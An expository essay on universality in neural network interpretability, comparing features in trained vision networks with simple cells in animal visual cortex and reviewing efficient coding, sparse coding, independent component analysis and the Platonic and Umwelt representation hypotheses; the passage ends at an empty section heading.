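# Convergent evolution and shared neural designs as precedents for universality in artificial neural networks

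## What universality arguments borrow from biology

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, universality is the claim that different networks, trained separately, form the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that one neuron, or one direction in the network's activity, responds to, such as an edge at a certain tilt or a dog's ear. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together perform a computation, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) state the claim in *Zoom In* as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

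Olah and colleagues offered universality as the last of three deliberately speculative claims. The other two were that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that weighted connections join features into circuits people can study and understand. They took their approach from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at that risk.

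Olah and colleagues point out that some features of trained networks also seem to exist in brains. They compare the study of networks to the study of cells and animal anatomy, where findings about one species carry over to others.

### Artificial neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. In the networks that Olah and colleagues studied, the rule replaces negative totals with zero. An input with a positive weight pushes the neuron's output up, and one with a negative weight pushes it down. A layer is a group of neurons working in parallel, and a deep network is a stack of layers in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a vision network, the first layer receives the colour and brightness values of the pixels.

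Training, rather than a programmer, normally sets a network's weights. They start as random numbers. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. For most of the networks discussed here, the examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the task is to name what a photograph shows. People choose the pictures, the task, the number of layers and the layout of the connections, but nobody chooses what a given neuron will respond to, so if two networks end up with the same detectors, that needs explaining.

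Most vision networks of the 2010s were convolutional, which means that each neuron takes its input from a small square patch of the image, and copies with the same weights cover the other patches. A first-layer neuron's weights therefore have the same layout as the patch, so one can display them as a small picture. In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show a few parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, that are strongest in the middle and fade towards the edge. Researchers describe such stripes with a Gabor function, and Olah and colleagues treat it as "a widely accepted fact" that first layers learn these patterns.

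### Simple cells and the Gabor function

Neuroscientists had found this pattern in cats decades earlier. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) defined the receptive field of a cell in the visual system as the part of the retina, or of the scene in front of the animal, where a stimulus can change the cell's firing. The term now also covers the pattern within that area, and researchers use it for artificial neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, working at Harvard, lowered fine tungsten electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and recorded from single cells while they projected spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen a metre and a half away. Their collaboration on these cells, which began with a 1959 paper, led to a Nobel Prize in 1981 (Robertson, 2009, *A celebration of the 50th anniversary*).

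In the retina, and in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between retina and cortex, neuroscientists had found only round receptive fields: a centre where light excites the cell inside a ring where light inhibits it, or the reverse. The cortex was different. Of the 303 cortical cells in the 1962 series, Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 as "simple". In these the excitatory and inhibitory zones lay side by side with straight, parallel borders between them, and a frequent arrangement was a narrow strip of one kind with a flank of the other kind on either side. A cell with an excitatory strip in the middle responded best to a slit of light that just covered the strip. Turning the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to weaken the response greatly or abolish it. Light over the whole field did next to nothing, because the two kinds of zone nearly cancelled out. Each cell had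 its own orientation, and no orientation seemed more common than another. (Hubel and Wiesel were less sure of the exact layout in 117 of the 233, which they had studied mainly with moving light.)

The Gabor function, which takes its name from the physicist Dennis Gabor, puts such a field into a formula by multiplying a wave by a bell-shaped hump. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted it to simple cells of macaque monkeys in this form:

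$$h(x', y') = A \, \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_{x'}^2} - \frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_{y'}^2}\right) \cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

The value $h$ is the effect of light at one point of the field, positive where light excites the cell and negative where it inhibits it. The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ give the position of that point, with $x'$ running across the stripes and $y'$ along them. One gets them from ordinary coordinates by moving the origin to the centre of the field, $(x_0, y_0)$, and turning the axes through the angle $\theta$ at which the field lies:

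$$x' = (x - x_0)\cos\theta + (y - y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x - x_0)\sin\theta + (y - y_0)\cos\theta$$

$A$ is the overall strength. The exponential is a hump that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further out. Its width across and along the stripes is set by $\sigma_{x'}$ and $\sigma_{y'}$. The cosine produces the stripes. Its frequency $f$ is the number of cycles per degree of visual angle, where a cycle is one positive and one negative stripe, and its phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes relative to the hump. When $\phi = 0$, a stripe sits in the middle, so the field is symmetrical and the cell responds best to a slit of light. The cell responds best to an edge when $\phi = \pi/2$, because a border between positive and negative then falls in the middle.

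The Gabor formula fits simple cells well. Jones and Palmer (1987) found the best Gabor function for each simple cell in their cat recordings, and the remaining error was statistically indistinguishable from random error. Ringach also found the formula a good summary of 70 macaque cells. But it covers a wide range of shapes. A Gaussian hump that is narrow compared with a stripe produces a nearly round blob with hardly any orientation, while a wide one produces a row of several stripes, and macaques have both kinds of field. The phases in Ringach's monkeys clustered around the symmetrical and edge-like kinds, whereas earlier studies of cats had found them evenly spread. Two visual systems can therefore both have "Gabor filters" and still differ in how many stripes the filters have and how many filters there are of each kind.

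With that caveat, a simple cell and a first-layer artificial neuron do much the same arithmetic. Ringach notes that simple cells behave largely as linear filters. They add up the light over the receptive field, counting it positively in some places and negatively in others, and a first-layer neuron does the same with its weights.

### From the first layer to the rest

Olah and colleagues begin with these Gabor filters and extend the claim with two questions. If later layers also contain meaningful features, would it be surprising for those features to recur across networks? And if the same features recur in several layers, wouldn't it be natural for them to connect in the same ways? The argument is suggestive, but neither step follows. Each unit in the first layer computes a single weighted sum of pixels, so it can compute only a narrow range of useful things, and the first layer might be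 the only one where separately trained networks almost have to learn the same features.

Much therefore depends on what Olah and colleagues saw in later layers. Their main evidence is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation. Curve detectors come in families that together cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues studied them in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and these images showed curves. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour in the family began to fire. They also wrote a set of weights by hand that largely reproduced the behaviour of the trained ones.

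As evidence for universality, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares curve detectors from four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It does the same for the high-low frequency detector, a less obvious feature that responds to fine detail on one side of its field and coarse pattern on the other. It also reports a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. The paper calls this evidence "anecdotal" because the researchers had not yet put enough work into comparing networks, and it leaves open whether the recurrence of a few low-level features is the exception or the rule.

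They were also cautious about earlier studies showing that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, meaning that they fire on much the same pictures. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would also be correlated, even though they detect different features. In their view, a proper test would characterise several features closely, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

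Brains may offer further support for universality. Neuroscientists believe that animals also have curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues would consider it extremely strong evidence if researchers first found a feature in an artificial network and then discovered it in an animal.

Olah and colleagues also use the comparison with cells and anatomy to show why universality matters for research. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles, or every animal an unrelated anatomy, probably no one would study cells in general, or the anatomy of more than a few important species. If universality holds in a strong form, interpretability researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. This seems right as a point about research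 strategy, but it gives no reason to expect universality. Species share organelles and skeletons largely because they inherited them, and two networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor in that sense.

### Homology, analogy and convergence

Biologists distinguish homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, from analogy, which is similarity of function without such inheritance. A human arm and a whale's flipper contain corresponding bones in the same order because both descend from the forelimb of one early four-limbed animal, although people use their arms to grasp and whales use their flippers to steer. Birds and butterflies both fly with wings, but none of their common ancestors had wings. Convergent evolution is the separate origin of similar traits in different lineages. Dolphins and sharks have similar streamlined outlines, but dolphins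 descend from land mammals that did not have this shape.

The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings. Both lineages inherited the same basic forelimb bones from their last common ancestor, but that ancestor could not fly. They evolved flight separately, bats using skin stretched between long fingers and birds using feathers.

Deep homology, a term from 1997, describes more awkward cases, in which separately evolved structures develop using genes or cell types inherited from a common ancestor. Legs and eyes are both examples. A mouse's leg has internal bones and a fly's leg has a hard outer casing, and biologists do not regard the two as versions of one ancestral leg. Yet related genes, Distal-less in the fly and the DLX family in the mouse, help both grow.

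These distinctions affect how strongly a biological precedent supports universality. If cats and macaques both inherited their simple cells from an early mammal, they count as one instance of the design arising, no matter how many other mammals also inherited it. If the design arose twice, there is more reason to think that something other than ancestry favours it, and that factor might also act on artificial networks.

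### Four levels of likeness

Two neural systems can be similar in one respect and different in another, just as a wing can be convergent while its bones are homologous. Comparing them is easier if we separate four levels: the problem the system solves, the features it represents, the circuit that computes those features, and the circuit's physical parts.

A cat's simple cell and a striped neuron in the first layer of AlexNet have similar features, since a Gabor function fits both. The problems they help solve overlap only loosely, because the cat has to move about and catch things while the network has to label photographs. Their circuits also differ. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell gets its elongated receptive field by adding up signals from many geniculate cells whose round fields lie in a row, whereas the artificial neuron takes its input directly from the pixels. They have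 no physical parts in common either, since the cat's circuit is made of living cells and the network is stored as numbers in a computer's memory.

Artificial networks can also behave alike on a task while computing the answer in different ways. The 2026 paper *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports this in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The models had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and the task was to compare numbers. Those of the Qwen family all used much the same circuit, in which a small set of attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) supplies the signal the task needs. In models from other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

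Another 2026 result, from vision, points towards more sharing. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* introduces a method for finding the features that two image classifiers share when they recognise the same thing, such as a rabbit. A few hundred shared features per pair were typically enough to reach 89 to 98 per cent of the accuracy of the full circuits in both models. The method finds these features by training one interpretive tool on the two models together, so the amount of sharing it finds depends partly on what the tool counts as a single feature.

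"The same circuit" can mean several things. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott distinguishes similarity of position, where a mechanism develops at a similar depth in two models, from similarity of relations, where the parts of a circuit relate to one another and to other circuits in much the same way. He notes that biologists define neural circuits partly by such relations.

At each level, then, one has to ask what two systems share and why. There are four main reasons they might share a feature, and more than one can apply to the same cell. The statistics of the input may determine the features, because any system that encodes natural scenes efficiently will develop much the same detectors. The task may determine them, together with the limits that a body and its surroundings impose, because only a few designs do the job well. Both systems may have inherited the feature,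 or genes that help build it, from a common ancestor. Or the rules by which neural tissue grows may produce the same pattern in two brains, whether or not the pattern is useful.

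## First view: the statistics of the input fix the features

Images of the natural world are highly predictable. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have almost the same brightness because they usually lie on the same surface, and the brightness jumps only where one surface ends and another begins. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites television engineers who measured this redundancy in the 1950s and found that it could be well above 90 per cent. If an eye sent the brain a separate signal for every point, most of what it sent would be redundant.

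Efficient coding is the theory that sensory neurons carry as much information as possible while using as few resources as possible. If it is right, the regularities of natural scenes largely determine what the neurons respond to.

### Barlow's economy of impulses

The physiologist Horace Barlow gave the theory its classic statement in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). He compared the students of the senses in his day to someone who examines a wing without knowing that birds fly. Such a person could describe the feathers and muscles correctly without understanding what the wing is for. Barlow wanted to know the purpose of sensory relays, the places where one set of nerve fibres passes its signals on to further neurons.

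His main answer was that relays recode messages so that their redundancy falls while little information is lost. He took both terms from information theory. A message that arrives with probability $P$ carries $-\log P$ units of information, so a rare message carries more than a common one. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused:

$$\text{redundancy} = 1 - \frac{H}{C\,T}$$

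Here $H$ is the average information in a message, $T$ is its average duration and $C$ is the maximum rate at which the channel can carry information. A newspaper can save space by not reporting last night's sunset without misleading anyone, because readers already assume that the sun set.

Barlow assumed that a relay can economise mainly by sending fewer impulses, the brief electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres. The best code therefore gives the most common input the output with the fewest impulses and keeps outputs with more impulses for rare inputs. His example has two incoming fibres, A and B, and two outgoing fibres, X and Y. In any short interval, each fibre either fires once or stays silent. Suppose A and B both fire rarely, and B hardly ever fires without A. The table gives invented frequencies that fit this description and a code that follows Barlow's rule.

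| Input | Occurrences in 1,000 intervals | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 900 | 0 | neither X nor Y | 0 |
| A alone | 50 | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| A and B | 45 | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 5 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The code reduces the traffic from 145 impulses to 105 without losing information, because each input has its own output. X now fires whenever exactly one of A and B fires, which neither incoming fibre signals by itself. A physiologist recording from X would find a detector of disagreement between A and B, which exists only because of how often the four inputs occur. Barlow predicted that the outputs of real relays would likewise correspond to rather complex features of the input, and that the code would change if the probabilities did.

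Barlow also noted that the sensory areas of the cortex have vastly more cells than incoming fibres. With more cells, a brain can carry the same information with fewer impulses. He speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level a very few active cells, perhaps a single one, might stand for everything an animal senses at a given moment.

The 1961 paper contains no experimental test, and Barlow apologised for that. He found it uninteresting, but did not rule out, that relays might be accidents of embryology or evolution that only pass signals along. Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, he wrote that he had been right to draw attention to redundancy but wrong to stress compression and economy in the number of neurons. He argued that an animal has to act on guesses about its surroundings, and can guess well only if it knows which things tend to occur together.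 In this later version, the statistics of the input still shape the features, but saving impulses is no longer the main reason.

### A fly's response curve

Atick separates two kinds of waste. A neuron may use some of its response levels much more often than others, or several neurons may carry the same information. Simon Laughlin studied the first kind in the blowfly.

The large monopolar cells of the blowfly's eye receive signals from the light receptors and respond to contrast, which is the difference between the brightness of a point and the average brightness around it, divided by that average. Each cell has only a few distinguishable response levels. If it is too sensitive, many different contrasts drive it to its maximum and become indistinguishable. If it is too insensitive, it responds to the ordinary contrasts of a scene with only a few low levels and rarely uses the rest.

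The best response curve uses every level equally often. Let $P(c)$ be the probability of contrast $c$ in the fly's surroundings, and let $o$ be the cell's response, which runs from 0 to $o_{\max}$. Equal use means that the probability of each response is the same, $1/o_{\max}$. The responses between $o$ and $o + do$ come from the contrasts between $c$ and $c + dc$, so the two probabilities must match:

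$$\frac{1}{o_{\max}}\,do = P(c)\,dc \quad\Longrightarrow\quad o(c) = o_{\max}\int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\,dc'$$

The integral is the share of natural contrasts that lie below $c$. If 30 per cent of the contrasts in the fly's surroundings are lower than a given contrast, that contrast should therefore produce 30 per cent of the maximum response. The slope of the curve is proportional to $P(c)$, so the cell is most sensitive to the contrasts that occur most often.

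Laughlin measured $P(c)$ by scanning dry woodland and lakeside vegetation horizontally, then recorded how the cells responded when a light suddenly became brighter or dimmer than a steady background. *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) reports that the response curve approximates the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts, as the derivation requires, and Atick calls the agreement "very good". This is strong evidence because the shape of the predicted curve comes entirely from measurements of scenery, which leaves almost nothing to adjust. The result applies in bright light, where noise is negligible, and concerns how strongly a cell responds. Explaining which pattern of light a cell responds to requires looking at the redundancy between neurons.

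### Whitening and the round fields of the retina

If two neighbouring light receptors have signals that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, reporting both wastes capacity, because each signal largely predicts the other. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Amplifying the difference and damping the sum gives two uncorrelated channels of equal strength. The difference channel is in effect a tiny receptive field, with one excitatory and one inhibitory zone.

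Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich applied this reasoning to whole images. Any image is a sum of striped waves of different spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, and its power spectrum, $R(f)$, gives the strength of the variation at each frequency $f$. The visual scientist David Field had found that the power spectrum of natural scenes falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so waves twice as fine have about a quarter of the power.

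A filter that multiplies the amplitude of each wave by $K(f)$ multiplies its power by $K(f)^2$. The outputs of the retina's neurons are uncorrelated when the filtered power is the same at all frequencies:

$$K(f)^2 R(f) = \text{constant} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K(f) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{R(f)}} \propto f$$

Engineers call this whitening, by analogy with white light, which mixes all colours. The filter's gain should rise in proportion to frequency, so that fine detail passes through more strongly than coarse variation.

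Noise limits whitening. Photons arrive at random times, and the receptors add fluctuations of their own. Suppose the noise has the same power at every frequency, and the image has 100 times as much power as the noise at 1 cycle per degree. At 10 cycles per degree, the image power has fallen a hundredfold and equals the noise power. Above that frequency, whitening would mostly amplify noise, so the best filter rises with frequency, peaks and then falls.

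In space, such a filter is a centre-surround field, like the round fields of retinal cells. It responds weakly to coarse variation because light in the surrounding ring subtracts from the response to light in the centre. Its response falls at high frequencies because the centre has some width, so the cell averages over neighbouring receptors and partly cancels their noise.

The theory can also be tested in dim light, where noise is stronger relative to the image and exceeds it at lower frequencies. The best filter should then stop suppressing coarse variation and average over a wider area. Atick presents measurements from cats and macaques that show this change. Both animals respond best to middle frequencies in bright light, but their preference for middle over low frequencies disappears as the light fades. Atick also applied the theory to colour. The most common retinal cells in primates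 compare red in the centre of their fields with green in the surround, or the reverse, while goldfish have cells that compare red with green at every point of their fields. Atick attributes such differences to what the animals see in their different environments.

Whitening does not fully determine the filter, though. The equation sets how strongly the filter should pass each wave but not how the waves should line up, so filters of many different shapes satisfy it. Requiring each cell to draw on as small an area as possible then gives centre-surround fields. These fields have no orientation, unlike those of simple cells in the cortex. The correlations between pairs of points depend mainly on the distance between them, and that dependence does not favour filters for upright stripes over filters for slanted ones.

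Pairwise correlations also fail to capture edges, which depend on relations among many points at once. Shifting the waves that make up a photograph at random relative to one another, while keeping the power of each, produces an image with the same power spectrum, and therefore the same pairwise correlations, but it looks like cloud. Atick thought it conceivable that a system that also removed the more complex regularities involving many points would process images much as the primary visual cortex does.

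### Sparse coding step by step

Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested an idea of this kind in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996). They described a small patch of an image as a sum of features:

$$I(x) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

$I(x)$ is the brightness at pixel $x$. Each feature $\phi_i$ is a small picture of the same size as the patch, and the activity $a_i$ is the amount of that feature in the patch, which may be negative. One can think of $a_i$ as the response of neuron $i$. Many different sets of features can reproduce the same patches. Olshausen and Field looked for a set with which most patches need only a few active neurons, a condition they called sparseness. The search minimises a cost:

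$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sum of the neurons' absolute activities, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, only accuracy matters. The total is lowest with every neuron silent if $\lambda$ is very high. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties on activity, of which this sum is the simplest, and got similar results.

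Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the features stay fixed and the program finds the activities for one patch. Write $r(x)$ for the residual, the part of the patch that the current sum fails to reproduce. The program then changes each activity in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \sum_x \phi_i(x)\,r(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i)$$

A neuron's activity grows when its feature resembles the residual, while the penalty $\lambda$ pushes it towards zero. A silent neuron stays silent unless the match exceeds $\lambda$. The neurons therefore compete, because once one feature accounts for an edge, the edge disappears from the residual and neurons with similar features have nothing left to respond to.

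In the second step the activities stay fixed and the program adjusts the features slightly, averaging over many patches:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x) = \eta\,\langle a_i\,r(x)\rangle$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the angle brackets stand for the average. Each active feature takes on a little of what the reconstruction lacked. The program also has to control each feature's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Otherwise it could double every feature and halve every activity, which would lower the sparsity penalty without making the activities any sparser. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths so that the activities kept a steady variance. Giving every feature a length of 1 serves the same purpose.

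A patch of two pixels shows how the data determine the best features. Suppose one system has two features of one pixel each, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Another has a "both pixels alike" feature, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a "pixels opposed" feature, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. All four have length 1, and both systems can reproduce any patch exactly, so only the summed activity differs:

| Patch | Activity with one-pixel features | Activity with alike and opposed features |
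|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ | $\sqrt{2} + 0 \approx 1.41$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $1 + 0 = 1$ | $1/\sqrt{2} + 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

The patch $(1,1)$ needs less total activation with a feature that matches it, while $(1,0)$ needs less with single-pixel features. Suppose a collection contains only these two patches and $(1,1)$ makes up a share $p$ of it. Total activation then averages $1 + p$ with single-pixel features and is always about 1.41 with the system that includes the matching feature, so the second system is better once more than about 41 per cent of the patches are $(1,1)$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly alike, so features that span several pixels need less total activation there.

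The example also shows why the penalty has to be on summed activity. If it were on summed squared activity, it would be 2 for the patch $(1,1)$ and 1 for $(1,0)$ in both systems. Any other measure that stays the same when the axes are rotated would also be equal for the two systems.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random features on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to flatten the power spectrum and remove the finest detail, roughly as Atick and Redlich propose the retina does. After training, most features were striped patterns that covered a small part of the patch, each with its own orientation and a limited range of spatial frequencies. The training used no labels, task or brain recordings. When they trained on artificial images made by adding together a few gratings, the method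 recovered the gratings. Given the demand for sparseness, the stripes in the main result therefore came from the photographs.

Sparse coding offers an explanation for why oriented detectors exist at all, which whitening does not. This leaves open whether these features match the full range of shapes that Ringach recorded in macaques.

### Independent components

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached similar filters from a different starting point. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters* (1997), they assumed that each image patch mixes sources that vary independently, and used independent component analysis to find filters that would separate them. Independence is a stronger condition than the decorrelation that whitening produces, because two uncorrelated signals can still depend on each other. For example, one may be large in magnitude only when the other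 is, even though their signs are unrelated.

In their method each filter $w_i$ computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $u_i = \sum_x w_i(x)\,I(x)$. An S-shaped curve then turns $u_i$ into an output $y_i$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the filters to make the joint entropy of the outputs, a measure of how varied they are as a group, as large as possible:

$$H(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_i H(y_i) - \text{(information that the outputs share)}$$

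This quantity rises when each output spreads more evenly over its range, as Laughlin found in the fly's cells, or when the outputs share less information, which was Barlow's aim. A single objective therefore addresses both kinds of waste that Atick described.

Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. The filters were localised and oriented, and some resembled Gabor functions. Their outputs were mostly near zero with an occasional large value, which made them sparser than the outputs of filters that only remove correlations.

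This result is only partly independent support for sparse coding. The S-shaped curve suits sources that are usually near zero and sometimes large, and a penalty on summed activity makes much the same assumption. The two methods solve the same mathematical problem when there are as many features as pixels, the reconstruction is exact, and the assumed distribution of the sources corresponds to that penalty. Their agreement still shows that the result survives a change of procedure. It also clarifies the condition on the data, which is that natural images consist of many structures, such as edges, and each patch contains only a few of them.

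### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

This view needs a further argument to explain trained networks, because people usually train image classifiers to produce correct labels without penalizing activity. Brains and classifiers could still have similar features because they process similar images. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) treat shared image statistics, along with shared tasks and similar network designs, as the null hypothesis that any deeper explanation must outperform. They propose that systems with limited resources do best if they encode the regularities that stay the same when circumstances change.

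In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) defend a strong version of this view. They argue that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are two shadows of one thing, and a model that learns enough from either kind of shadow should recover the same world. Huh and colleagues extend the argument to brains, citing Barlow for the idea that brains and machines both have to extract the underlying structure of their inputs.

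A representation here is a function $f$ that turns each input into a list of numbers. Huh and colleagues describe it by its kernel, the table of inner products between the lists for every pair of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$$

Two models have similar representations if their kernels are similar, which means roughly that they place the same inputs close together. The argument for convergence has three premises.

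The "multitask scaling hypothesis" is that fewer representations can perform $N$ tasks well than can perform $M < N$ tasks well. Each additional task or item of data adds a constraint, so a model trained on more of both has fewer acceptable solutions. Predicting text already involves many tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives theoretical support for the hypothesis, provided that the tasks together span the underlying structure of the data.

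The "capacity hypothesis" is that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge on a shared representation. This follows if a best representation exists, there is enough data, and larger models can come closer to that representation. Models trained on different objectives converge on the same representation only if those objectives have similar optima.

These two premises don't rule out two models giving the same answers through quite different internal computations. The "simplicity bias hypothesis" addresses this with the idea that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and that this tendency grows stronger with size. Large models should therefore avoid the many needlessly complicated solutions and settle on a smaller set.

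Huh and colleagues also derive what the common endpoint could be, in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each means of observation is a one-to-one function: every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and nothing gets lost. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best solution has a kernel that equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

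$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

$P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities. Two things that occur together eight times as often as they would by chance get the value $\log 8$, and two unrelated things get zero. Since observation is one-to-one, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only text arrive at the same kernel. Huh and colleagues checked this on real data by working out the relations between colours from how often they occur together in photographs and, separately, from language models. Both layouts roughly matched that of human perception.

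Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a set of test tasks had kernels more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Others have disputed what such scores measure, and according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus on what the "Platonic" endpoint is.

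Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that networks share features and circuits. Rotating all the lists of numbers together leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks can have identical kernels while their individual neurons respond to different things. The two systems in the two-pixel example have the same kernel, and only the penalty on activity makes one better than the other. For two networks to have the same features, something like sparseness has to pick out the particular directions. The kernel also doesn't determine which circuit computed it.

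The paper acknowledges that the derivation strictly holds only for one-to-one observation. The sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture, and no description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total eclipse. The paper suggests that when inputs carry different information, the overlap between them limits how similar two representations can become. The hypothesis also covers only systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and for a narrow purpose a shortcut can work better than a faithful model of the world.

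## Second view: task, body and surroundings fix the features

Bees can't see red, but they can see ultraviolet light, which reveals patterns on flowers that are invisible to people. A bee and a gardener therefore receive different statistics from the same flowers, and they want different things from them. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt, German for surroundings, for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on.

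Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, propose that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, its senses, its ways of moving and acting, its goals and its energy supply. An artificial network's Umwelt depends on its architecture (the number and layout of its layers and connections), its training data and its training objective. Two systems develop similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap. Alignment should usually be partial, with some systems sharing some representations. Two people may represent faces similarly but differ in the finer details, while a person and a fly share much less.

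The statistics of natural scenes are only one constraint on a visual system's features. The system also keeps only information useful enough to justify the resources needed to process it. A human would need a brain about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as sharply as the centre of gaze. An animal that has to dodge fast-approaching objects may do better with fast, coarse vision, while some hunters need fine detail, though neither has a worse model of the world. Likewise, a network that tells dog breeds apart and one that finds tumours detect different features because they do different jobs.

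Bosch and colleagues therefore expect many local optima, each the best compromise for some set of constraints, instead of one best representation for every system. Constraints can overlap in ways that are not obvious. For example, echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers deliver very different signals, but all of them can reveal a solid object in the way. They accept that all animals may share a few basic features for reasons like this, but deny that such features show a general tendency towards one ideal model of the world.

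### The Anna Karenina reading

In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues used the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way," to describe the possibility that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues adopted this idea and added, in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality. Bosch and colleagues think this view treats every difference between systems as error, either noise or a sign of incomplete learning.

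That is stronger than what Huh and colleagues claim. They accept limits to convergence when inputs carry different information; for example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. The disagreement is about whether any remaining differences between capable systems that receive the same information would be mistakes or could be useful.

Bosch and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that differences are systematic and useful. The most striking examples come from comparing species. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that serve as a star compass. A universalist can accept the shrimps and the birds by making an exception for different sensors, but the moth is harder to explain this way because people can see the stars too. Bosch and colleagues also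 cite a finding that brain connectivity patterns across species reflect evolutionary relationships, but inheritance from common ancestors would produce this result even if the differences were of no use.

Representations also differ between individuals of one species. People who learn to read develop a brain region that responds to written words, and people who spent their childhood playing Pokémon can develop one that responds to its characters. These cases show that experience shapes representations, but they are also consistent with the first view, because people with different experience have seen different images.

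Artificial networks also differ from people in consistent ways. Most image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape, and better performance does not always make a network's representations more like the brain's. Bosch and colleagues also note that networks differ when researchers change their depth or merely their random starting weights. The effect of starting weights is a problem for their hypothesis, because two networks with the same architecture, data and objective have the same Umwelt, so the Umwelt cannot explain why they differ. The same constraints must therefore allow more than one good solution.

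### Why harder tasks should leave fewer solutions

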